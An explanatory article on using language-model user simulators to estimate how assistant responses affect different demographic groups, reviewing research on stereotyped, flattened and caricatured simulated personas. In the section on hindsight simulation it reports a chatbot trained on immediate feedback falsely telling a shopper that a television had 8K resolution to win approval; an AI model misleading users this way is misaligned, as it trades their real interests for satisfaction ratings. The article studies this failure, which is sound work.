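# Demographic Caricature in Simulated Users and Estimates of How AI Responses Affect Different Groups

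## How language models are used to estimate what a response does to different users

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that a company has trained to answer people's requests. A language model can also write the user's side of the conversation. Given a description of a person and an instruction to stay in character, it will produce requests, complaints and decisions that such a person might make. A language model prompted or trained to act as a person using an assistant is called a user simulator.

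Developers use simulators to test and train assistants, and to estimate what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether the user buys the wrong product, finishes the task, or comes away in a worse state. If the description of the simulated user mentions age, gender, ethnicity or disability, the same procedure gives separate estimates for each group, which provide a first answer to whether the assistant serves some people worse than others. Because no real people take part, a gap between two groups in the results may match a gap among real users, or it may only reflect the caricature that the model often writes when its instructions contain a word like "elderly".

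### Why developers simulate users

The usual way to learn how an assistant affects people is to recruit participants and observe them. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve simulated studies run for industry partners and lists three obstacles to using real participants. Recruitment is slow when a study needs people with a particular illness or job. Attributes are also correlated in real populations, so a developer who finds older customers struggling cannot easily separate the effect of age from that of, say, income. And an untested design may annoy or harm the first customers who use it. Cost and speed also motivated *MatrAIx* (2026), a system for testing digital products on simulated users. The study ran 18,189 trials over eight tasks and examined how reactions, such as hesitation after a price rise, varied with the simulated person's background.

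Researchers cannot ethically study some outcomes in a human trial. For example, no ethics board would let them expose volunteers to a chatbot that reinforces delusions to count how many get worse. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying people's use of AI over long periods, proposes simulation as one approach to such cases, but acknowledges that simulated users have problems with stereotyping and are poor at revealing risks absent from the model's training data.

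Other outcomes take time to appear. A shopper can rate a chatbot immediately but learns whether its advice was good only when the product arrives. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of work and home life in which an early action could have delayed results. Their evidence concerns whether the simulated days are coherent (with fewer near-duplicate actions, for instance), not whether a real person's 60 days would go that way.

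There is some reason to take the general idea seriously. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for simulating research subjects with language models, cites a test by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 experiments with representative US samples. After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, the mean difference an intervention makes across everyone in a study. This is close to what a developer wants to know about a response, except that averaging removes any differences between groups.

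### One estimate, step by step

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example of a consequence estimate, which is a simulator's prediction of what a response leads to for the user. The paper addresses a flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that uses people's judgements of an assistant's replies to train it towards replies they like. People usually judge a reply before they have acted on it, so an assistant can do well by raising false hopes. The paper proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which uses a model to simulate what the user does next and how it turns out, and collects the feedback only after that.

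In one case from the shopping environment, the simulator was given a description of a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one. The chatbot could see the specifications of the three available sets, but the customer could not. Set A had 8K and cost $1,860, set B had no resolution specified and cost $1,010, and set C had 8K and cost $1,438. The customer asked which sets qualified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that B had 8K, and the simulated customer bought B. A chatbot trained with hindsight named C as the cheapest qualifying set, and the customer bought C.

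Next, the customer learns from a simulated outcome whether the purchase meets the requirement, and then gives a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues also use a fixed rule to calculate a second score, which they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest qualifying option divided by the price the customer paid. Buying C scores 1, while buying A would have scored 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

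The chain runs from a user description to a response, a decision, an outcome and a score. In the main experiments, one language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, supplied both the customer's behaviour and the outcomes.

In the shopping setting, a small assistant (Llama-2-7B) trained on immediate feedback, without hindsight, reached a mean satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale the researchers had converted to run from −1 to 1, but a mean utility of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, and utility rose to 0.18. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. The researchers then tested two versions of another small assistant, one trained with simulated hindsight and one without, on 200 participants in the United States across ten shopping scenarios. Participants who used the hindsight-trained version had a mean utility of 0.43, compared with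 −0.16 for those who used the other version. Their regret rate, based on whether they chose to return the item, was 23%, compared with 64%. The two groups had been about equally satisfied at the time of purchase.

A separate check compared the simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each. It preferred the same store as the human majority in all ten, and its actions matched participants' actions with 95% accuracy.

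This is good evidence about shoppers with a stated requirement, but much weaker evidence about demographic groups. The simulated customer has a requirement and prefers low prices, but has no age or ethnicity. The requirement largely determines the right purchase, so people have little room to differ, and a majority vote hides most of any remaining differences. Liang and colleagues report no results by demographic group and leave simulation tailored to individual users for future work.

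Their theoretical argument doesn't resolve this problem either. It holds that the assistant has no incentive to distort the customer's expectations, because inaccuracies in the simulated outcomes do not depend on what the assistant told the customer. This seems right, since mean utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately. But an error can be independent of the assistant's words and still depend on the description of the user. Training may well work despite such an error, but a comparison between groups would be unreliable, because the error would look exactly like a difference between people.

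### Simulators that rate each reply

A more recent design asks the simulated user for an opinion at every turn and leaves out the later outcome. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) observe that real users often rephrase a request without mentioning that the last answer failed. They therefore trained simulators to write a private assessment, called a latent evaluation state, before each new message. It contains a first-person thought about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instruction, and a reaction (critique, praise or neutral), with a few words of feedback if the reaction is critique or praise. The design appeals to developers partly because it saves computation. Training an assistant on the simulator's own ratings removed the need for a second model as judge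 and cut the computation for a training run by more than half.

The training data were about 130,000 English conversations between real people and ChatGPT. These logs don't record users' private assessments, so the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer them from what each user typed next. They then tested the simulators on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing in which the human users had scored the assistant. Simulated and human ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 across the three sizes of trained simulator, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for untrained models of the same sizes that were only instructed to act like a user. The improvement was statistically clear for the two smaller sizes but not for the largest. A correlation of 0.4 is high enough to be useful in training, but it leaves much of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

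The simulated thought covers only what a user could check at a glance, such as format or whether the reply dealt with every part of the request. This is realistic, but it means that the false claim about the 8K television could earn full marks, which is the failure hindsight simulation was meant to catch. The simulators received a summary of what the user wanted from the conversation but no demographic description, and Naous and colleagues do not break down the ratings by group.

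### From one estimate to a table by group

Adding a group to either design takes one line of text. Demographic prompting means telling the model the simulated person's age, gender, ethnicity, disability or similar attributes and little else. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, describes persona and demographic prompting as the dominant way to construct synthetic users. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models stand in for participants in psychology experiments, contains a typical example. One version of its prompt tells the model to take part as a human participant, and another adds three lines giving an age, a gender and a level of education.

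In the television example, a developer would run the conversation many times with a customer of 28 and many times with a customer of 74, keep everything else fixed, and write the mean scores in separate rows. Two definitions then make the rows comparable. For a group g and two possible responses, A and B:

response effect for g = mean outcome of g under A − mean outcome of g under B

differential impact between g and h = response effect for g − response effect for h

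Suppose users ask an assistant how to dispute a bank charge. Response A sets out the steps, and response B links to the bank's help page. The outcome is the percentage of users who complete the dispute. The numbers are invented.

| Age group | Outcome under A | Outcome under B | Response effect (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| 40–64 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 65 and over | 60 | 30 | +30 |

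Users aged 40–64 do 10 points worse than the youngest group whether they get response A or B. The response effect is the same for both groups, so the differential impact between them is zero. For users aged 65 and over, the response effect is 30 points, three times that for the youngest group, so the differential impact between these two groups is 20 points.

People easily confuse three questions about groups. The first is whether their outcomes differ, which one column is enough to show. Under A, the figures are 80, 70 and 60. The second is whether a response affects them differently (differential impact), which requires comparing both columns. The third is whether the assistant answers them differently, which the table can't show because everyone in a column gets the same response.

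Suppose the assistant, once released, gives A to users who seem young and B to users who seem old. The developer would observe 80% success in the youngest group and 30% in the oldest, a gap of 50 points. Thirty of those points come from giving older users the worse response, and would disappear if they also got A. Closing the remaining 20-point gap would take a third response or another kind of help. A developer can test for unequal answers without simulating outcomes by sending the same request with different details about the user and comparing the replies.

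Tables from actual studies are harder to interpret. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to severe psychological harm. They had GPT-5 write 2,160 variations across 24 combinations of age, gender and income, including the messages each user would send as the crisis deepened. Four assistants answered those messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. Among non-neutral replies, the odds that a reply was judged to make harm less likely were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults (an odds ratio of 0.765), and 29.4% higher for low-income users than for high-income ones. They conclude that the models tend to perform worse with elderly users.

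Maybe they do. But the scenarios for different groups differed in content as well as in the label, by design, since the aim was to explore distinct routes to harm. The judge also saw the scenario description, demographics included. So the figure for elderly users could mean that the assistants gave them worse answers, that GPT-5 had written them harder situations, or that GPT-5-mini marked similar replies more severely when the user was old. The regression also pools the four assistants, so it gives no response effect, although data in which four assistants answer identical messages could in principle give one. (Demographics explained only about 3% of the variation in any case, and factors such as the choice of assistant and the type of harm explained nearly all the rest.)

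The product can also vary with the group. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026), simulated young children talk to a companion called Bobo, those in middle childhood talk to a study aid called Tutor Book, and adolescents and young adults each get a different emotional companion. This makes each conversation more realistic, but any comparison between age groups also compares different products.

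Zhu and colleagues describe three study designs, each of which answers a different question. A study can hold the simulated users fixed and vary what they encounter, hold what they encounter fixed and vary the users, or vary both. Only the third measures differential impact, which is how the effect of a change in what users encounter differs between users. In a study of the second kind, they gave each of 50 simulated drivers a twin with the same background and travel priorities. The twins differed only in whether they volunteered their preferences to a car assistant or waited for it to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant satisfied preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often for the twins who volunteered them.

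Matching of this kind controls what goes into the simulator, but it can't ensure that the simulator portrays a group accurately. In another of their studies, simulated specialists reviewed a patient's record for a clinical trial. The association between profession and review priority, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.928 with persona descriptions and 0.063 without them. The descriptions produced nearly all of the difference between professions, and the study had no real pharmacists or pathologists to show how large that difference should have been.

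### Why a developer would want the table before release

Cost is not always the main reason for simulating users. Liang and colleagues paid participants $1.10 each for a five-minute task, and their main study had ten people for each assistant in each of ten scenarios. Repeating it for each of the 24 groups in the psychological-risk study would take 4,800 people and cost a little over $5,000 in payments at the same rate. However, ten people for each combination of group, assistant and scenario is far too few to detect a modest difference between groups.

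The developer would have more difficulty recruiting the right 4,800 people, some of them children and some of them seriously ill, and getting permission to put them through a simulated crisis with an assistant that may make it worse. It would also have to repeat the study for every new version of the assistant. Simulating the table requires no recruitment and exposes no one to that risk, and the developer can rerun it with the same simulated users each time the wording of a response changes.

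It also comes early enough to act on. Before release, a developer who sees the last row of the bank example can make A the default response, or spend a limited budget for human testing on people over 65 first. Zhu and colleagues recommend roughly this second use. They offer their results as hypotheses for human studies, and note that their error intervals measure variation within the simulation, not how far it is from real users. After release, the developer would have to find the problem among customers who had already failed to get their money back, and could do so only if the records showed their ages.

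## How a demographic label produces a stereotyped simulated user

Each row in a table of simulated groups starts from a label in the prompt, so the table can be no more accurate than the model's interpretation of that label. In the summer of 2023, researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration. The reply presented poor eyesight as the source of the person's political opinions. It began with their inability to see the crowds at the border and attributed their views to sounds and other people's descriptions.

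The reply comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), which compares simulated people with real ones. The study covers 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 people who held it and 100 who did not, for a total of 3,200 participants, and asked the outsiders to speak for the group. They then told four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to speak from the perspective of a person with that identity living in America, and collected 100 answers from each.

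Everyone answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Two others were about political issues, chosen because the groups disagree about them most in a large election survey. For race and gender, the researchers also used more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. Before comparing answers, they deleted phrases like "as a woman" so that the label itself could not create a difference.

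### Text about a group and text by its members

Language models learn mostly from web text, whose writers seldom state their age, ethnicity or disability. A blind woman reviewing a restaurant usually has no reason to mention her sight, whereas an article about blind people uses the word "blind" throughout and may well have been written by a sighted journalist. A prompt containing the words "a person with impaired vision" therefore resembles the article more than the review, so the model writes like the article. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal, meaning that the simulated member of a group talks the way outsiders think members talk. Anthis and colleagues similarly worry that an explicit label may steer a model towards text like a blog post on race or gender, as well as towards what people of that race or gender write.

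To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or outsiders. One of their measures converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then compares each simulated answer's distance from the nearest member's answer with its distance from the nearest outsider's answer. The other five measures use average distances, shared wording or ratings on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for each identity on each question.

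On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The two political questions together give 48 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 of these for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for a White person. The constrained tasks showed no such effect, since identity made little difference to the answers.

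Wang and colleagues suggest that White people top the first list because White Americans rarely remark on being White, so the word tends to appear in text by other people. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are often discussed in public by people outside those groups. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the study did not examine who wrote what in the training data. A further test gives it some support. When a name such as Darnell Pierre replaced the label "Black man", answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real members, as expected if names accompany text written by people in a group and labels accompany text about them.

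The study's design gives two reasons for caution about the exact counts. The 24 comparisons reuse the same 200 human answers, so they are far from 24 independent tests. Also, for many identities, members and outsiders did not differ significantly. The difference was clearest for groups such as Black people and Black women. Where members and outsiders barely differ, it is a small error for simulated users to be closer to the outsiders.

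Misportrayal also probably can't explain everything the study found. Outsiders' answers tended to make life in a racial group seem harder than members' own answers did, and the models' answers made it seem harder still. A model that only imitated outsiders would have made it seem about as hard as they did. GPT-4 overstated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women. Part of the excess may come from the difference in raters, since participants rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the simulated ones.

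### Why simulated members of a group sound alike

Real members of a group also disagree with each other more than simulated members do. Wang and colleagues found less variety in the simulated answers for all four models and all questions, on nearly all of their four measures. On the five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. Simulated non-binary people often gave the same account of others ignoring their pronouns. The real participants included someone who identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they", and someone who wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary in other people's eyes.

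Making the models' word choice more random did not fix this. GPT-4 began to produce nonsense while its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. They argue that this favours the most likely answer and erases differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

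The argument seems incomplete. Suppose 60% of a group would answer A to a question and 40% would answer B. The usual training penalty is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. The average penalty is 0.67 for a model that gives A a probability of 0.6, and 0.98 for a model that gives A a probability of 0.9. In this simple case, training penalizes exaggerating the majority, and a perfectly trained model would reproduce the 60/40 split. Flattening must then come from imperfect learning, from training text in which answer B rarely appears next to the group's name, or from a later stage of training.

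Anthis and colleagues point to a later stage, instruction tuning, which rewards the model for replies that people rate highly. When a user mentions a demographic attribute, the model can get higher ratings by producing what that user would probably like. The safest guess is what the most common type of person in that group would like.

If 60% of a group like reply A and 40% like reply B, always giving A pleases 60% of them, while giving A and B in proportion pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A model in the habit of always giving the group's most popular reply would plausibly portray the group's most typical member every time a developer told it to play someone from the group. Anthis and colleagues add that users may learn to exploit this habit by mentioning an attribute when they want the stereotyped reply, which would reinforce it.

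They argue for this mechanism without testing it, and the evidence from Wang and colleagues is mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially flat answers, which Wang and colleagues think is likely due to the way OpenAI aligned them. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, which was trained on data without the usual moralising replies, also gave flatter answers than people did. Because that model was still trained as an assistant, its results don't show whether the flatness comes from that training or from the earlier stage of learning to predict text. A cleaner test would compare a raw text predictor with the assistant built from it, using the same identities and questions.

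All of these models are now old, but Wang and colleagues predict that newer ones will have the same problems as long as developers train them in the same way. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) partly tests this prediction on GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. Simulated people with different backgrounds expressed plausibly different preferences, but the differences disappeared on cognitively demanding tasks. A statistical test of those tasks found no sign that the persona mattered for GPT-5 (p = 1.000) and no clear sign for Gemini (p = 0.120). If the same holds for age, a simulated customer of 28 and one of 74 would want different televisions but make the same mistakes, or none, when comparing prices.

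### The label as the only explanation

Demographic prompting has one problem that no change in training would fix. If a developer varies only the label, every systematic difference between the simulated groups has to come from the label. People aged 74 and 28 differ in income, health and experience with computers, and 74-year-olds also differ from each other in all of these. The model is given only the age, so it can either ignore it or treat it as the reason for the answer.

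Wang and colleagues call this essentialising, which means treating an identity as a fixed and inherent cause of how someone thinks and talks. GPT-4 produced openings such as "Hey sis" and "Oh, honey" when playing a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man. Anthis and colleagues describe the usual combined effect as high diversity across groups and low diversity within them. The stereotyping index measures this by comparing the share of variation in answers that group membership explains in the model with the share it explains among people.

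Some developers add labels only to get a wide range of test users, and care less about whether each one is realistic. Even for this purpose, labels seem to be a poor choice. Wang and colleagues put three open-ended questions to the models, including one about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. They collected 99 answers for each way of varying the prompt and measured how many distinct ideas came up. Random personas of at least five sentences, with details like the name of a cat or a favourite meal, tended to give the widest range on three of the four models. On the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. No model needed race, gender, age or disability to reach its widest range. (One of the measures flatters the random personas, because the answers often repeat their details.)

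Recent papers disagree about whether adding detail to a demographic label reduces the distortion it causes. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that a simulated population's personality scores move closer to human norms as the profiles become more detailed and realistic, and it attributes most of the known problems with diversity and bias to a lack of detail. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) finds that richer descriptions make personas more alike, both in the model's internal representations and in behaviour, and that the effect is stronger for some attributes than for others.

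Both findings could be right, because the first concerns how well a whole population matches human norms and the second how far apart the personas are. If bare labels place groups too far apart, the personas have to move closer together, up to a point, to become accurate.

But longer prompts can introduce their own distortions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put personas into simulated social networks and found that the instructions in the personas, not just the demographic labels, were the main reason the networks polarised.

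### Measuring caricature without human answers

The comparison with members and outsiders used 3,200 participants, and a developer who simulates users to avoid recruiting people will rarely have such data. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a test that needs only simulated text. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, which together define a simulation in their scheme. They borrow their definition of caricature from writing on drawn caricatures, which exaggerate the features that distinguish their subject from others.

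The test uses a default persona, "a person", and a default topic, which means no topic is given. Suppose the persona being tested is a non-binary person and the topic is how to read guitar music. GPT-4 writes 100 online forum comments as a non-binary person on that topic, 100 as "a person" on the same topic, and 100 as a non-binary person with no topic given.

The next step measures individuation, which is whether the label makes a recognisable difference. A classifier, a program that learns to sort items into classes, trains on 80% of the comments about guitar music to distinguish the non-binary person's comments from the default person's. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% is the individuation score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a portrayal with that score cannot be a caricature.

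Real groups differ on some subjects, so a recognisable difference is not necessarily a fault. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure exaggeration, which depends on what makes the comments recognisable. They compare what the persona writes without a topic with what the default person writes on the topic, and list the words that are significantly more common in each. For a non-binary person and the topic of dressing for a funeral, the persona list includes "gender", "identity" and "binary", and the topic list includes "funeral", "family" and "colors". They average the embeddings of the words in each list and subtract the topic average from the persona average, which gives an axis V that points from the topic towards the persona.

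Every comment then has a position along this axis, given by its cosine similarity with V, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Write S(p,t) for the comments by persona p on topic t, S(–,t) for those by the default person on the topic, S(p,–) for those by the persona without a topic, and cos(S,V) for the average similarity of a set of comments with the axis. Then:

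exaggeration = (cos(S(p,t),V) − cos(S(–,t),V)) / (cos(S(p,–),V) − cos(S(–,t),V))

The score is how far the label moves the comments from the default person's, as a fraction of the distance from the default person's comments to what the persona writes with no topic. A score of 0 means the simulated person writes about guitar music as the default person does, while 1 means the topic makes no difference to where the persona's comments fall. With invented positions of −0.2 for the default person, 0.4 for the persona without a topic and 0.1 for the persona on the topic, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

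Cheng and colleagues applied the test to 14 labelled personas covering age, gender, ethnicity and political views. They used a forum setting, with general and specific topics, and an interview setting, with 30 questions from opinion surveys. In both settings, the classifier distinguished every persona from the default better than chance. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 0.95 for each persona.

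In the forum, simulations of non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative people had the highest exaggeration scores. In the interviews, the top five were non-binary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle-Eastern people. On the guitar topic, simulated non-binary people wrote that playing let them transcend the limits of gender, or that music follows no gender norms. Simulated men wrote that the step-by-step explanations were helpful.

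General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, with the most in health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. To check that specificity was responsible, the researchers wrote health prompts at five levels of detail, from the single word "health" to a question about the best thing a person had done for their mental health during a very dark period. Exaggeration fell as the prompts became more specific. Perhaps a one-word topic leaves the model little to write about except the label. This suggests that a simulated user disputing a particular bank charge will be less of a caricature than one chatting about money, although the study did not simulate people using an assistant.

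The score does not measure whether a persona's baseline is itself stereotyped, which is a major limitation. The baseline is the set of comments the simulated persona writes when given no topic. Simulated women scored among the lowest, yet their comments were full of stereotypes. With no topic, they wrote about how satisfied they were with a new vacuum cleaner, while simulated men wrote about laptops and phones. A simulated woman's comments about holidays get a low score if they leave out this baseline material, such as the vacuum cleaner.

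Conversely, a high score does not prove that the portrayal is wrong. Some generalisations about groups are accurate, and distinguishing them from inaccurate ones requires data on people, which the score does not include. Anthis and colleagues point out that about 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies in 2024 were men, so a simulation with equal numbers of men and women would be less accurate. But 60% of American pharmacists are now women, so a simulation in which most of them are men would be inaccurate.

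The scores come from the 2023 version of GPT-4. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating societies of agents, includes a rerun of the test, but on GPT-3.5, an even older model.

### Gender and ethnicity

Simulated women can misrepresent real women even though their caricature scores make them look fairly safe to use. On political questions, they were closer to men's imitations of women than to real women in 26 of 48 comparisons, almost as often as for people with impaired vision. A simulated woman can stick to the topic and still express views that men expect women to hold. Simulated non-binary people look unsafe to use on both the caricature scores and the comparison with human answers.

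The word lists in *CoMPosT* show what the ethnic caricatures consist of. In its examples, "heritage", "proud", "traditions" and "celebrate" mark a Hispanic person, and "racism", "conversations" and "together" mark a Black person. The list for a White person includes "racism", "privilege", "listen" and "educate". One would expect this from a model whose training text used the word "White" mainly in discussions of race, and it fits the finding that simulated White people resembled outsiders' versions in 23 of 24 comparisons. Simulated Asian people had relatively low scores, which surprised Cheng and colleagues, who suggest that implicit defaults in the model may be responsible.

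In the more recent *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues studied the content of stereotypes by having 193 people and five openly available models rate 50 groups defined by combinations of attributes. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and groups such as White heterosexual men more positively. The distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline derived from differences within the human ratings.

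Khan and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced human ratings equally well for all groups, using a ratio that would be 1 if they did. In every model, the ratio fell below the researchers' threshold of four-fifths for race, disability, nationality, language and socio-economic status. These results show that a model's associations with a label are less accurate for some labels than for others, even without role-play. They can't show how a simulated user would behave, because the models gave opinions about groups rather than answering as members of them.

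### Age

There is less evidence on age. *CoMPosT* includes personas aged 20, 40 and 80, and the 80-year-old was among the five most exaggerated personas in the interviews but not in the forum. In the forum, the words that distinguished the 80-year-old on the topic of food included "technology", "online", "learn" and "changes". The prompt mentioned an online forum, which may have encouraged these words, but the other ages had the same prompt and none of the words appear in their lists in the printed examples. An AI assistant is also technology, so any simulated conversation with one could trigger this stereotype.

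Wang and colleagues compared simulated members of three generations with real people and singled out only the youngest generation as misportrayed. Their oldest group, Baby Boomers, covered ages 59 to 77, and only four of its 100 members were 75 or over. So the study gives no reason to think that simulated people in their sixties are especially inaccurate, and it provides almost no information about people in their eighties, whom developers would find hardest to recruit.

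Newer work deals with older people directly. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) examines how models represent ageing in the stories they write, and *Elder-Sim* (2026) is a platform for simulating elderly people with stable personalities. Both subjects differ from a developer's question of whether simulated older users of an assistant behave like real ones. Characters in stories are not using an assistant, and a simulated person's personality can be stable but unrealistic.

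### Disability

*CoMPosT* has no disabled persona, and Wang and colleagues have two, one with impaired vision and one with attention deficit disorder. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) cover more conditions in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*. They prompted three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral) to imagine being a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression, and to write a social media post introducing themselves and, for instance, sharing the day's emotions. They compared 360 posts from each model with about 1,250 posts from disability forums on Reddit, written by people who said they had a disability.

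A sentiment analysis program classed 96% to nearly 100% of the simulated posts as positive, depending on the model, and 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. Another program, designed to detect signs of depression, found moderate signs in 26% of the Reddit posts and severe signs in 20%. It found none in any post by GPT-4o-mini, including the 60 in which the model was supposed to be a person with depression. The simulated posts were full of words like "community", "journey", "grateful" and "proud". Real people wrote more about jobs, pain, school, doctors and money.

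Some of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. People often turn to a forum when something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums was specifically about depression, whereas a post introducing oneself tends to be upbeat. The cheerfulness also need not come from the disability label, since the simulated men in *CoMPosT*, who had no disability, were delighted with their new laptops. Assistants tend to be positive in general, which Anthis and colleagues attribute to training them to be helpful, and that tendency would produce much of the same result. These explanations account less easily for the simulated people with depression who show no sign of it.

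Bombieri and colleagues also compared disabled personas with personas described only as "a person", which better isolates the effect of the label. Topics such as careers and entertainment appeared disproportionately in the unlabelled personas' posts. One would expect this pattern from essentialising, in which disability crowds out the rest of a person's life.

The direction of the distortion can depend on what the model has to produce. Bombieri and colleagues describe another study in which models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 filled in demographic questionnaires as disabled people and gave themselves lower education, income and life satisfaction. These profiles seem to be the opposite of the cheerful posts, though it is not clear how much of this is error, since disabled people do have lower socio-economic status on average. These studies don't rule out that a simulated blind user would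 write a stereotypically courageous comment and then give a stereotypically low satisfaction score.

Positive stereotypes are also hard to detect. People often describe those with Down syndrome as cheerful and affectionate, which is kind but leaves little room for individual character. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a stereotype detector to a system that lets designers talk to simulated people with Down syndrome, and interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about it. The interviews showed that stereotypes are hard to define and can enter through the tone of a reply or the design of the interface as well as through the training data. The interviewees were close to people with Down syndrome but did not have it themselves. Their judgement may well be good, but relying on it is a milder form of the problem Wang and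 colleagues warn about, in which outsiders speak for the group.

None of this evidence covers what a disabled user does when a product fails. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026), a paper on generating reports of accessibility faults, notes that user simulators have focused on recommender systems and general behaviour rather than the physical effort and frustration of disabled people facing a faulty interface. A simulated blind user may write a convincing post about blindness and still have no trouble with a reply that a screen reader cannot read aloud.

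## Exaggerated differences between groups in simulated answers

Opinion surveys are good for measuring how far apart a model puts different groups, because thousands of real people have already answered the questions and stated their age, education and politics. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, uses ten questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. It also uses 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as corruption, immigration and religion in 63 countries. The human answers come from 14,704 Americans in the first survey and 91,774 people in the second.

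For each question, the researchers drew about 100 of these people and gave their demographic profiles to four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B. An American profile listed age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. A cross-cultural profile listed age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area. One version of the prompt asked for a single answer, and the other asked for a probability for each possible answer.

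In the probability format, the overall mix of simulated American answers was very close to the real one, at a distance of 0.011 to 0.023 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. The models were worse at predicting individual answers. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. The table was right for about 59% of the American answers, and no model beat it. On the cross-cultural questions, the table was right for about 39%, compared with 17% to 28% for the models.

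### The stereotyping index

A simulated population can have accurate totals and still put the wrong people on each side of a question. To detect this, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. They code the answers as numbers and split the total variation into two parts: how far the group averages lie from the overall average, and how far individuals lie from the average of their own group. Then:

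η² = variation between groups / total variation

stereotyping index = η² in the model − η² among people

η² (eta squared) is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. Among real people it is usually small. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of how simulated personas become alike, puts typical group differences in personality at 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average). With two groups of equal size, such differences explain between 0.2% and 6% of the variation.

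The models' figures were often far higher. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures are about 10% among people and 60% to 69% in the models. The typical index is much lower than in these extreme cases. The table gives medians for the single-answer format and the number of pairs of question and demographic attribute whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

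| Model | Median index, US | Interval excludes zero | Median index, cross-cultural | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 5 of 8 | 0.087 | 30 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 10 of 12 | 0.107 | 31 of 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 7 of 12 | 0.030 | 22 of 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.051 | 6 of 8 | 0.136 | 31 of 32 |

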